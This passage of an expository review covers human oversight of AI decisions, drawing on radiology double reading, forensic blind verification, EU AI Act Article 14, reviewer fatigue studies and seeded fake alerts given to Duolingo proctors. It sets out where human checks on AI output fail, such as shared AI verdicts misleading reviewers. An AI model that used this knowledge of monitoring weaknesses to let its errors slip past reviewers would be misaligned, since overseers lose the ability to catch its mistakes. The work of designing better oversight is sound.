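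On the household-robot questions, for example, one of Shi's routers measured confidence by asking the AI for five answers and counting how many agreed. Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer all five times on unsafe tasks, so the router kept it. People would have corrected 39 of these answers from Sonnet and 18 from Gemini. Across the three datasets about unsafe or deceptive behaviour, this router and the two versions that chose by reading the question all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. In the other five datasets, the figure was 3–4%.

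The usual remedy is to have people also review a random sample of the cases that the system didn't flag. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in AI software, illustrates the arithmetic. The researchers' initial filter kept 780 bug reports, of which 264 turned out to describe the kind of fault they wanted, and excluded 6,729. Two people then checked 600 of the excluded reports and found four that the filter should have kept. The estimated number of missed reports is

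$$\frac{4}{600}\times 6{,}729\approx 45.$$

The filter found about 264 of 309 relevant reports, or 85%. Because this estimate rests on only four misses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

A sample like this measures the problem but does little to fix it, because roughly 41 of the 45 missed reports would still go unchecked. An organisation can use it to learn whether its threshold is safe and to find examples of what the AI misses. The estimate will be too low if reviewers overlook errors. If they missed 30% of errors, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, finding four would imply nearly six in the sample.

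Finding no errors in a sample is reassuring only if the sample is large. If the true error rate is $q$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen cases contain no errors is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to about 5% when $n=3/q$. *Counting the Bandages* therefore recommends about $3/q$ clean checks, with $q$ set to the highest acceptable error rate, before anyone claims that a task needs no review. To rule out an error rate of 1%, an organisation needs about 300 clean cases.

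By this standard, many checks are too small. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), people checked the 40 items on which an AI was least confident and 24 others chosen at random. They confirmed the AI's decision on 35 of the first group and all 24 of the second. The higher rate in the random group suggests that the AI's confidence was informative, but finding no errors in 24 items is still consistent with an error rate of almost 12%.

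Abou Mrad and colleagues add that the people who check the sample shouldn't see the AI's verdict, since it could mislead them too. They also recommend sampling cases where the AI and the clinician agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. High-risk cases deserve extra checks, but an organisation should analyse the results of those checks separately, because the error rate in high-risk cases doesn't represent the whole queue.

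Errors can also remain in cases that the AI flags. In the food-benefit simulation, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards. Combining flags with ordinary review therefore protected better against errors the AI missed than against errors it flagged but people failed to correct.

### What to tell the reviewer

People may judge a case differently if they know that an AI has passed it to them. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 online participants, who each looked at 80 of the photographs that the system had left to people. They chose the photographs so that the AI's own prediction was right on half of them. With each photograph, participants saw either no information about the AI, a note that it had deferred, its prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

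Participants who saw only the note were right on 61.9% of photographs, compared with 58.4% when they saw nothing. Showing the prediction, with or without the note, lowered accuracy from an average of 60.2% to 57.8%. On photographs the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that people inferred from the note that the photograph was difficult and so concentrated harder, but the researchers didn't test this. They also warn that the results may not apply to other tasks.

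A later medical experiment, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. In it, 259 clinicians read cases of patients with acute breathing failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and the AI made a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold the prediction.

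| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented the rise in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the cases without AI always came first. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference.

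Bondi's participants had a single question to answer, while Jabbour's clinicians saw some of the AI's predictions but not others. Seeing a prediction of pneumonia may have drawn the clinicians' attention away from heart failure. It may therefore be safer to withhold all of the AI's predictions on a case it passes to a person, but neither experiment tested this.

The message could also give the general reason the case was sent to a person. "The AI was unsure" suggests looking harder, while "this scan comes from a new machine" indicates what to look for. If the rule is unclear, the reviewer needs to be able to say so and pass the case to someone who can settle it. Random checks are harder to explain, because a reviewer who knows a case was chosen at random may assume the AI got it right and take less care. An organisation can avoid this by telling reviewers that their queue mixes random checks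 with doubtful cases, without saying which are which.

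## Bringing in a fresh reviewer

An organisation can escalate a case to a second reviewer to avoid relying on one person's judgment. The second reviewer is most useful if they judge the case before learning what the first reviewer or the AI concluded. In English breast screening, second readers who could see a colleague's decision to recall a woman agreed with it more often than those who couldn't. But independent reviewers disagree more, so someone has to settle more disputes. Even independent reviewers can make the same mistake, because some cases are hard for everyone.

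### What the second person hasn't seen

An organisation can hide three things from a fresh reviewer, separately or together: the first reviewer's verdict, the AI's verdict, and the history of the case, such as a note about why a colleague was worried. If it hides only the first reviewer's verdict, both reviewers still start from the same AI output. The history is harder to hide because some of it is evidence. A radiologist needs last year's mammogram, for example, but not a colleague's note that this year's looks suspicious.

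There are four common ways to involve another person:

| Arrangement | What the other person sees | What it is best for |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second review | The case, without earlier verdicts | Catching mistakes nobody has noticed |
| Open second opinion | The case and the earlier verdicts | Advice on a known difficulty |
| Arbitration | A case on which two reviewers disagree, often with their verdicts | Reaching a decision |
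| Group discussion | The case and everyone's reasons | Combining different kinds of knowledge |

An arbitrator usually reviews only the cases on which the first reviewers disagree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist decided only the answers on which they differed. This kind of arbitration can't correct a mistake that both reviewers made, so it works best when they seldom make the same mistake.

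### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of an AI's errors. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of what the first missed, and together they miss 4%. If the second instead misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 10%. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 \times m_{2|1},$$

where $m_1$ is the share of errors that the first reviewer misses and $m_{2|1}$ is the share of those that the second also misses.

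A shared AI verdict raises $m_{2|1}$ even if the reviewers never communicate, because the same wrong verdict can mislead both. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who saw the AI's verdicts was wrong on 45 of the 900 cases the AI got right and 70 of the 100 it got wrong. An unaided reviewer was wrong on 180 and 40, respectively. The next table shows what happens when two such reviewers judge every case, assuming their errors are independent within each group of cases.

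| Who sees the AI's verdict | Both wrong where the AI is right | Both wrong where the AI is wrong | Both wrong in total | Disagreements to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers | 2 | 49 | 51 | 128 |
| Neither reviewer | 36 | 16 | 52 | 336 |
| One of the two | 9 | 28 | 37 | 261 |

Two reviewers who both see the AI's verdict are each wrong on 11.5% of cases. If their mistakes were independent across all 1,000 cases, they would share about 13, but they share 51. The mixed pair, in which only one reviewer sees the verdict, shares the fewest mistakes because that reviewer benefits from the AI's correct verdicts and the other is not exposed to its wrong ones. This helps only if someone can settle the 261 disagreements well.

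An organisation can also settle disagreements by a fixed rule. Suppose both reviewers see the AI's verdict and an objection from either is enough to overturn it. Together they catch 51 of the AI's errors, compared with 30 for one reviewer, but they also overturn about 88 correct verdicts instead of 45, so the number of correct decisions falls from 885 to 863. If both have to object, they catch only nine errors but overturn only about two correct verdicts, and the number of correct decisions rises to 907. Letting either reviewer overturn the verdict therefore makes sense only when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

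### Double reading in breast screening

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) measured what a second reader adds when they can't see the first reader's assessment. They studied 99,013 mammograms from a Dutch region where either radiologist's suspicion was enough to recall a woman. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first readers found. The invasive cancers found only by the second readers were more often low-grade, so some might never have caused harm.

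The two readers couldn't see each other's verdicts, but they still tended to miss the same cancers. Of 866 known cancers, including those that emerged before the next screening, the first readers missed 250, or 29%. If the second readers had independently missed 29% of those 250, both readers would have missed about 72 cancers, but they both missed 168. Some of these cancers probably weren't visible on the mammogram, and others may have been hard for anyone to see. Both readers could also see whether the person who took the images would have recalled the woman, and that shared cue could have misled them both, as an AI's verdict could.

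Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used the records of 1,119,191 women in England to check whether second readers copied first readers. The screening software hid the first reader's opinion from the second for about a third of the women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the probability that the second reader also recalled her was 69.8% if that opinion was hidden and 74.7% if it was visible. Hiding the opinion made almost no difference when the first reader saw no reason to recall, so the second readers seem to have copied only decisions to recall.

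In England, cases go to arbitration when the two readers disagree about recalling a woman, but many centres recall her without further discussion if both agree to. A second reader who copies the first reader's decision to recall can therefore bypass a useful check. Of the women recalled after a blind second reading, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% after an open one. The programme detected almost the same share of cancers either way, 82.4% with blind reading and 82.6% with open reading. Differences between centres probably explain part of the difference in recalls, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, even though they made their decisions before the second reading.

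A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues describe, found a different effect when every disagreement led to a recall. Blind second reading had higher sensitivity than open reading (83% versus 76%) but also a higher recall rate (3.3% versus 2.9%). Blinding increases disagreement, so its effect depends on what the programme does when readers disagree.

Arbitration can reduce the recall rate below that of either reader. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women in England. Among women at their first screening, first readers recalled 9.57% and second readers 8.86%. After arbitration, 7.52% were recalled.

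A group can also act as the fresh reviewer. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues audited a weekly meeting in Bath that discussed 395 patients, including some whom both readers wanted to recall (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2022*). The group recalled 212 patients, of whom 51 had cancer, and decided against recalling the other 183. Whether it was right about those 183 depends on how many later turn out to have cancer.

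### Pooling independent diagnoses

An organisation can combine several independent judgments, for example by majority vote, instead of asking someone to settle a disagreement. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the organisation would do better to follow its best reviewer.

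In a 2016 paper on medical diagnosis, Ralph Kurvers and colleagues studied how pooling doctors' judgments depends on the doctors being similarly accurate. In *Diagnoses*, a summary of that work, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development recommends using doctors' accuracy as a key criterion when forming groups. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for images of the spine. Pooled ratings were better than the average rater's, but they beat the best rater's only when the raters were similarly accurate.

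Pooling works particularly well when there are many possible answers. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* tested a method on 1,333 cases in which each doctor had independently listed possible diagnoses. Software matched the doctors' wording to standard medical terms. Under one scoring rule, it gave each doctor's first choice one point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then added up the points for each diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*.

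The gain may be so large partly because doctors who are wrong often choose different wrong diagnoses, while those who are right choose the same one. Yes-or-no decisions lack this advantage because there is only one wrong answer. Showing every doctor the same AI suggestion could also remove the advantage by drawing them towards the same mistake.

Even a small group can help. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that two physicians' combined lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than one physician's, and that accuracy kept rising as groups grew to nine. Groups of nonspecialists were also more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

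### Second opinions beside the AI's answer

Those studies pooled judgments people had made alone. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested what happens when someone sees a second opinion together with the AI's answer. Online participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another worker's answer, made without AI.

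The second opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When the opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, participants followed the AI's wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right answers about 6 points more often. At those rates, the second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right in less than about two-thirds of cases. In this study it was right in three-quarters of them, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

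Many of the second opinions were poor. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that the workers who agreed with the AI most often were right about 72% of the time. Two other sets of workers, chosen because they agreed with it less often, were right only about 52% and 42% of the time, but their opinions still reduced reliance on the AI. The median participant finished the experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of almost 300 words, so most participants can't have read the reviews properly. A careful reviewer with a competent colleague might do better.

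In a second experiment, 516 people saw the same second opinions, labeled as coming from either a person or another AI. The label made no significant difference.

In a third experiment with 336 people, some could request a second opinion, but only about a third of these ever did. The 31 who requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI followed its wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people without the option. Under-reliance did not rise significantly among these 31. This result is promising, but the group was small and had chosen to ask for help. Among everyone who had the option, under-reliance rose. People also requested opinions almost as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, so a request was a poor indicator of an AI error.

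### Procedures from forensic science

Forensic laboratories often have a second examiner verify a fingerprint match. In blind verification, that examiner doesn't know what the first concluded. An FBI error in 2004 showed the danger of verification that isn't blind. The FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings after a computer search returned his print as a possible match. The FBI examiners who verified the match knew that a colleague had already made it, and an expert appointed by the court agreed with them. Spanish police later matched the print to someone else.

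Other information about a case can mislead examiners too. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) describes research by the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror in which fingerprint experts declared more matches when they heard that a witness had placed the suspect at the crime scene. The witness might well be right, but an expert who relies on the witness no longer provides separate evidence from the fingerprint.

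Dror and colleagues developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to control when examiners receive information. For fingerprints, it works roughly as follows:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print.
2. The examiner compares the two prints and records a conclusion.
3. The examiner sees further information only if the task requires it, and documents any change of mind.

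An expanded version for other kinds of expert judgment puts the most objective and relevant information first and the most suggestive last. In AI-assisted review, the second reviewer could judge the original case, then see the AI's evidence, then its verdict and finally the first reviewer's opinion. The reviewer would still see everything, and the record would show what changed their mind. DiCiro and Sreenivasan recommend the expanded procedure for mental health assessments in court, but they cite a review which found that few studies in that field describe effective ways to reduce bias.

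Later information can improve a blind judgment. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a clinician graded the importance of medical facts without seeing an AI's grades, then reconsidered 15 disagreements after seeing the AI's grades and reasoning. The clinician kept ten grades and changed five. The changes depended on details of the consultation that the clinician had not weighed in a quick first pass, such as signs of laboured breathing in a feverish child. The clinician saw the AI's grade and reasoning together, so deference to the AI may also have contributed to the changes.

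Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had physicians check AI-written treatment plans against 161 requirements. Two physicians judged the plans independently. A third, who could see both opinions, then reviewed every requirement concerning safety and every one on which the first two disagreed. Wang and colleagues say that this was not blinded independent scoring.

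Showing the third physician both opinions makes sense for settling a disagreement, because the third physician needs to know what the disagreement is about. It is a weaker check on safety requirements where the first two physicians agreed, because the third knows their answer before looking. Recording the third physician's own judgment before revealing the others' would have served both purposes.

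### Whom to ask

A second reviewer also has to be good at the task. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study by David Dobolyi and colleagues, who compared six facial-recognition systems with nearly 4,000 people. People who scored higher on a standard test of face recognition judged the similarity of faces more like the algorithms did. Dobolyi points out that the average person may be no better than a particular system, and argues that organisations should measure reviewers' ability as they measure an AI's.

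The study doesn't show that the highest scorers are best at catching an AI's mistakes. These people and the algorithms may agree because both are usually right, but the same lookalikes might fool both. An organisation could test this by asking candidates to judge a mix of known false matches and true ones. It should choose people who catch the false matches that its current reviewers miss (a low $m_{2|1}$), as well as for overall accuracy.

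Seniority affects how independent the second reviewer is. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations in Scotland, where the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion and identity. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced of the two than when the second was. The researchers found no link between agreement and cancer detection, but with only 11 readers they could easily have missed one. Less experienced reviewers are probably most useful as a check if they give their opinion before seeing a senior colleague's.

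A second AI is usually cheaper than a second person. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 trial by Gilbert and colleagues that compared one reader using software with two readers in 28,204 women. The single reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and the two readers found 7.06. The single reader with software recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

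A second AI adds much only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and a person may be more likely to make different mistakes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that groups combining physicians and language models did better than groups of only one kind, which they attributed to physicians and models making different errors. This is a reason to get a person's independent judgment as well as a second AI's, rather than asking the person to approve what two AIs have agreed on.

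### The European two-person rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

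Knowing about automation bias may not help much by itself. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about this bias made people less likely to follow wrong automated instructions, but no less likely to miss events that the automation failed to report.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from security camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive it as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

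The Act's explanatory text allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Even if they check separately, both may see the match that the system proposed, so a wrong match could mislead them both. A stricter check would show each person several similar faces without revealing which one the system had chosen.

Under the original Act, Article 14 was to apply to biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moves to 2 August 2028.

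### Cost, delay and shared responsibility

A second reading can be inexpensive. Coolen and colleagues report that a Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, of which less than 10% paid for radiologists. With two readers, each reading therefore cost less than about €3.30, and the second readings cost less than €4,000 for each extra cancer found. That figure excludes the cost of testing the 530 women whom the second readers recalled unnecessarily, and the worry the recalls caused them.

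Disagreements add further work. De Vries and colleagues measured agreement between readers on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They estimated that a pair scoring 0.4 would send 36 more cases per 1,000 to an arbiter than a pair scoring 0.8. An arbitration group that meets weekly, like the one in Bath, can also delay a decision by several days, which might be acceptable for a screening result but not for a patient in an emergency department.

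People may also take less care when they know someone else will check their work, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose this raises the first reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 40%, and the second reviewer misses half of the errors the first one missed. Together they miss 20% of errors, the same as one careful reviewer. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists might have read differently without a second reader to rely on. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to report.

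An organisation can reduce this risk by recording each reviewer's verdict separately, so that neither can rely on the pair's joint result. It can also send only some cases, chosen partly at random, for a second review, without telling the first reviewer which ones. The first reviewer then has a reason to treat each decision as final.

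## Pausing or rotating reviewers when performance drops

An organisation can have a struggling reviewer take a break, or rotate them to other work while a colleague takes over the queue, instead of bringing in a second person for each case. It can schedule pauses in advance, let reviewers choose when to pause, or trigger a pause when it sees signs that performance has dropped.

The case for pausing reviewers when their performance drops is weak at present. Volunteers in laboratories become less attentive within half an hour, but mammogram readers in England who read up to 200 cases without a break showed no clear drop in the cancers they found, and they raised fewer false alarms as they went on. Confirming that one reviewer has become much worse can take weeks of test cases, and by then a short break is unlikely to be what they need.

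### Four problems that look alike

When more errors get through, the organisation has to work out why, because each cause needs a different response.

| Problem | How fast it develops | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance: the reviewer looks less carefully during a long run of similar cases | Minutes to hours | A short break or a different task |
| Fatigue: the reviewer is tired from a long shift | Hours to days | End the shift and hand over the remaining cases |
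| Loss of skill: the reviewer can no longer judge cases well alone | Months | Practice without the AI, or training |
| A worse AI: the software makes more errors than it used to | Overnight after an update, or gradually | Pause the AI |

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of an AI's errors. If the AI's error rate rises from 1% to 5%, missed errors rise from two to ten per 1,000 cases, even though the reviewers still catch the same share. A manager who saw only the number of missed errors might send the reviewers on a break and leave the faulty AI running. The reviewers may not report the problem themselves, since most physicians in the heart-sound trial did not notice that their AI was failing.

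Seeded cases, which have known answers, can help separate these causes. If each one contains a planted AI error, the organisation knows how many errors reviewers should have caught. When reviewers still catch the usual share of planted errors but disagree with the AI more often on ordinary cases, the AI or the mix of cases has probably changed. If one reviewer's catch rate falls, the problem probably lies with that reviewer, but if everyone's falls at once, the cause is more likely to be the workload, the instructions or the interface.

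### What a triggered pause assumes

A triggered pause makes sense only if three things are true:

1. Reviewers do worse the longer they work.
2. The organisation can detect the drop while a pause would still help.
3. A pause restores their performance.

### Vigilance in laboratories and clinics

During the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss more submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and more aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They began to miss more of these jumps after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended half-hour shifts. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. It has influenced rules such as breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage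 screening.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the subject in a medical database but only four from real workplaces. A wartime radar study showed a clear fall in performance, a Norwegian breast-screening study showed a small one, and a later radar study and a baggage-screening study showed none.

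Their own analysis covered 360 readers and more than a million women in English breast screening. It tracked how readers' decisions changed with the number of cases they had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes.

| | Start of session | 100th case | 200th case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women the reader wanted to recall | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| Average time per case | 73.7 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 55.1 seconds |

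The readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in cancer detection. Easier cases coming later did not explain the pattern, because in half of the data two readers worked through the same batch in opposite orders, and both wanted to recall fewer women as they went on.

The result was not statistically significant, but it is still compatible with a modest decline. The reported odds ratio means about 4% lower odds of detecting a cancer after 100 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% lower to 2% higher. The Norwegian study found a similar fall of 5% over the first 100 cases, although the English researchers treat it as partly conflicting with theirs. In Norway, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women over those cases and detected cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000, or one fewer cancer detected for every 50 false alarms avoided.

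Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers mainly raise their threshold for recalling a woman, rather than become less able to see a cancer. In AI-assisted review, a similar shift could make reviewers less willing to overturn the AI's verdicts as the day goes on, and let more of its errors through.

Sustaining performance is probably easier in screening than in watching radar. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas a radar signal disappears. The readers could also stop when they liked, so those who felt their attention slipping may have taken a break before it affected their work. The results therefore apply more to reviewers who control their own pace than to those who must keep up with a queue.

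### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down until they choose the easy or safe option. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on parole boards. The share in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that tired judges tended to refuse requests because refusing was easier and left things as they were.

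*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) describes two objections to the fatigue explanation. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard argued that prisoners with lawyers were more likely to appear soon after a break. Glöckner argued that judges aim for sessions of a certain length. Favourable rulings took about two minutes longer than refusals, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break could produce a similar pattern without being tired. Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the upcoming cases, which would have made this difficult.

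Meier and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, collected 804 more rulings from the same setting. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 60% to 30%, a much smaller drop than in the original study, and neither objection seemed to explain it. But nobody knows which prisoners deserved parole, so a fall in approvals doesn't by itself show that the judges made more mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the cause was tiredness, hunger or a bad mood.

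A much larger study of Swedish nurses found no such effect. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) used records of 231,076 calls to a medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. A journal accepted the analysis plan before the researchers had the data, so they couldn't pick the analysis with the most striking result.

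The researchers compared tired nurses with fresh ones during the hours when shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and those on the afternoon shift for 0.6 hours, but both took calls from the same pool of patients. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of call. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if tiredness had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

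In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the increase more likely reflects different kinds of patients calling at different times, partly because of clinics' opening hours, than growing caution in tired staff. The percentages alone could easily have led someone to conclude that fatigue affected the ratings.

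Their study measured how nurses' ratings shifted, not whether they were right. If tired nurses made more mistakes in both directions, the average rating might not have changed. The nurses also had decision-support software and regular breaks, and most shifts lasted six to eight hours.

Performance may drop late in very long shifts. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainee radiologists who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. Serious discrepancies between their first reading and the final one occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. Hanna and colleagues studied 2.9 million examinations and also found that serious discrepancies were more common on longer shifts and towards the end of them. Fatigue might not explain the whole difference, because harder cases may arrive late in a shift, but these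 results support limiting shift length more than interrupting someone after an hour.

### Whether a break helps

Rest breaks reduced the vigilance decrement in several, but not all, of the laboratory experiments that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite. Results from workplaces are less encouraging. In the baggage-screening study, one group worked for 20 minutes at a time and another could stop whenever they chose, up to an hour. Both groups detected the same share of simulated weapons and other threats, though the screeners felt more engaged when they chose when to stop. The Swedish nurses' ratings didn't change noticeably after a break either.

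In English breast screening, readers raised fewer false alarms as they worked, but a break partly reversed this. Readers whose recall rate had fallen to 3.2% returned to about 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, and to 5% after a night off, without finding significantly more cancers. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had already reported a higher recall rate just after breaks at one centre. A mid-session pause could therefore cause needless recalls.

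The data for the 2024 analysis came from CO-OPS, a trial of a different remedy for falling vigilance. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that if two readers read a batch in the same order, both will be least alert for the same women. If one starts from the other end, each woman should have at least one alert reader. The trial randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

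| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was significant. The confidence interval rules out the gain the researchers had hoped for, which was one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women. The result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision, so second readers copying first readers doesn't explain it.

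The simplest explanation is that there was no decline to counteract. Readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first. A typical batch had only 35 cases, about half an hour's work, but the later analysis found no clear decline in much longer sessions either. CO-OPS did not test breaks, so it can't show whether they help reviewers whose attention does fall.

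### Detecting a drop with seeded cases

Even where performance does fall, showing that it has fallen for one person takes a lot of evidence. Suppose a reviewer normally catches a share $p_0$ of planted errors, and the organisation wants to know if that has dropped to $p_1$. If it accepts a 5% risk of flagging a reviewer who hasn't changed, and wants an 80% chance of flagging one who has, the number of seeded cases it needs is about

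$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

| Drop in catch rate | Seeded cases needed | Working days at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 8 | 4 |
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 15 |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 55 |

A reviewer who goes from missing one error in five to missing two in five would therefore work for three weeks before the organisation could flag them. It would flag them if they missed ten or more of the 29 seeded cases. This also depends on the organisation already knowing the usual catch rate. If it has to estimate that rate from seeded cases too, it needs about 64 before the drop and 64 after.

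With a new test every three weeks, a reviewer whose catch rate never changed would have more than a 50% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. The organisation could require two failed tests in a row before flagging a reviewer, but this takes six weeks and would detect a real drop to a 60% catch rate only about 60% of the time.

Three weeks may be soon enough to notice a loss of skill, but it is too slow for deciding who needs a break this afternoon. The organisation can still learn about vigilance by pooling reviewers' results. Thirty reviewers who each see two seeded cases a day produce about 1,200 results in a month. Comparing cases seen early in a session with those seen late would then be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate of about six percentage points from 80%. If catch rates fall after, say, 90 minutes, the organisation can schedule a break for everyone at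 that point without judging any individual.

Seeding can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. If a reviewer handles 100 cases a day and the AI gets one of them wrong, adding two planted errors triples the number of errors they see. Radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancer was more common, so seeding may likewise raise the measured catch rate. That could be a benefit in itself, because reviewers might also catch more of the AI's real errors.

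### False alerts in an English exam

The language-learning company Duolingo has tested its reviewers with seeded AI errors. People take its English exam at home, and proctors later watch the recordings. An AI flags "copy-typing", which means typing out text from another source instead of composing an answer. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake copy-typing alerts to 170 past sessions in which neither the AI nor the proctors had found cheating. They mixed these sessions into the proctors' ordinary work without telling the proctors. The test-takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment couldn't harm them.

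The proctors rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo then revised its guidelines to tell proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. It also removed "irregular typing patterns" from the list of supporting evidence. This was sensible, because the AI bases its alerts on typing patterns, so a proctor who cited them was repeating the AI's evidence. In a second round with 170 new sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

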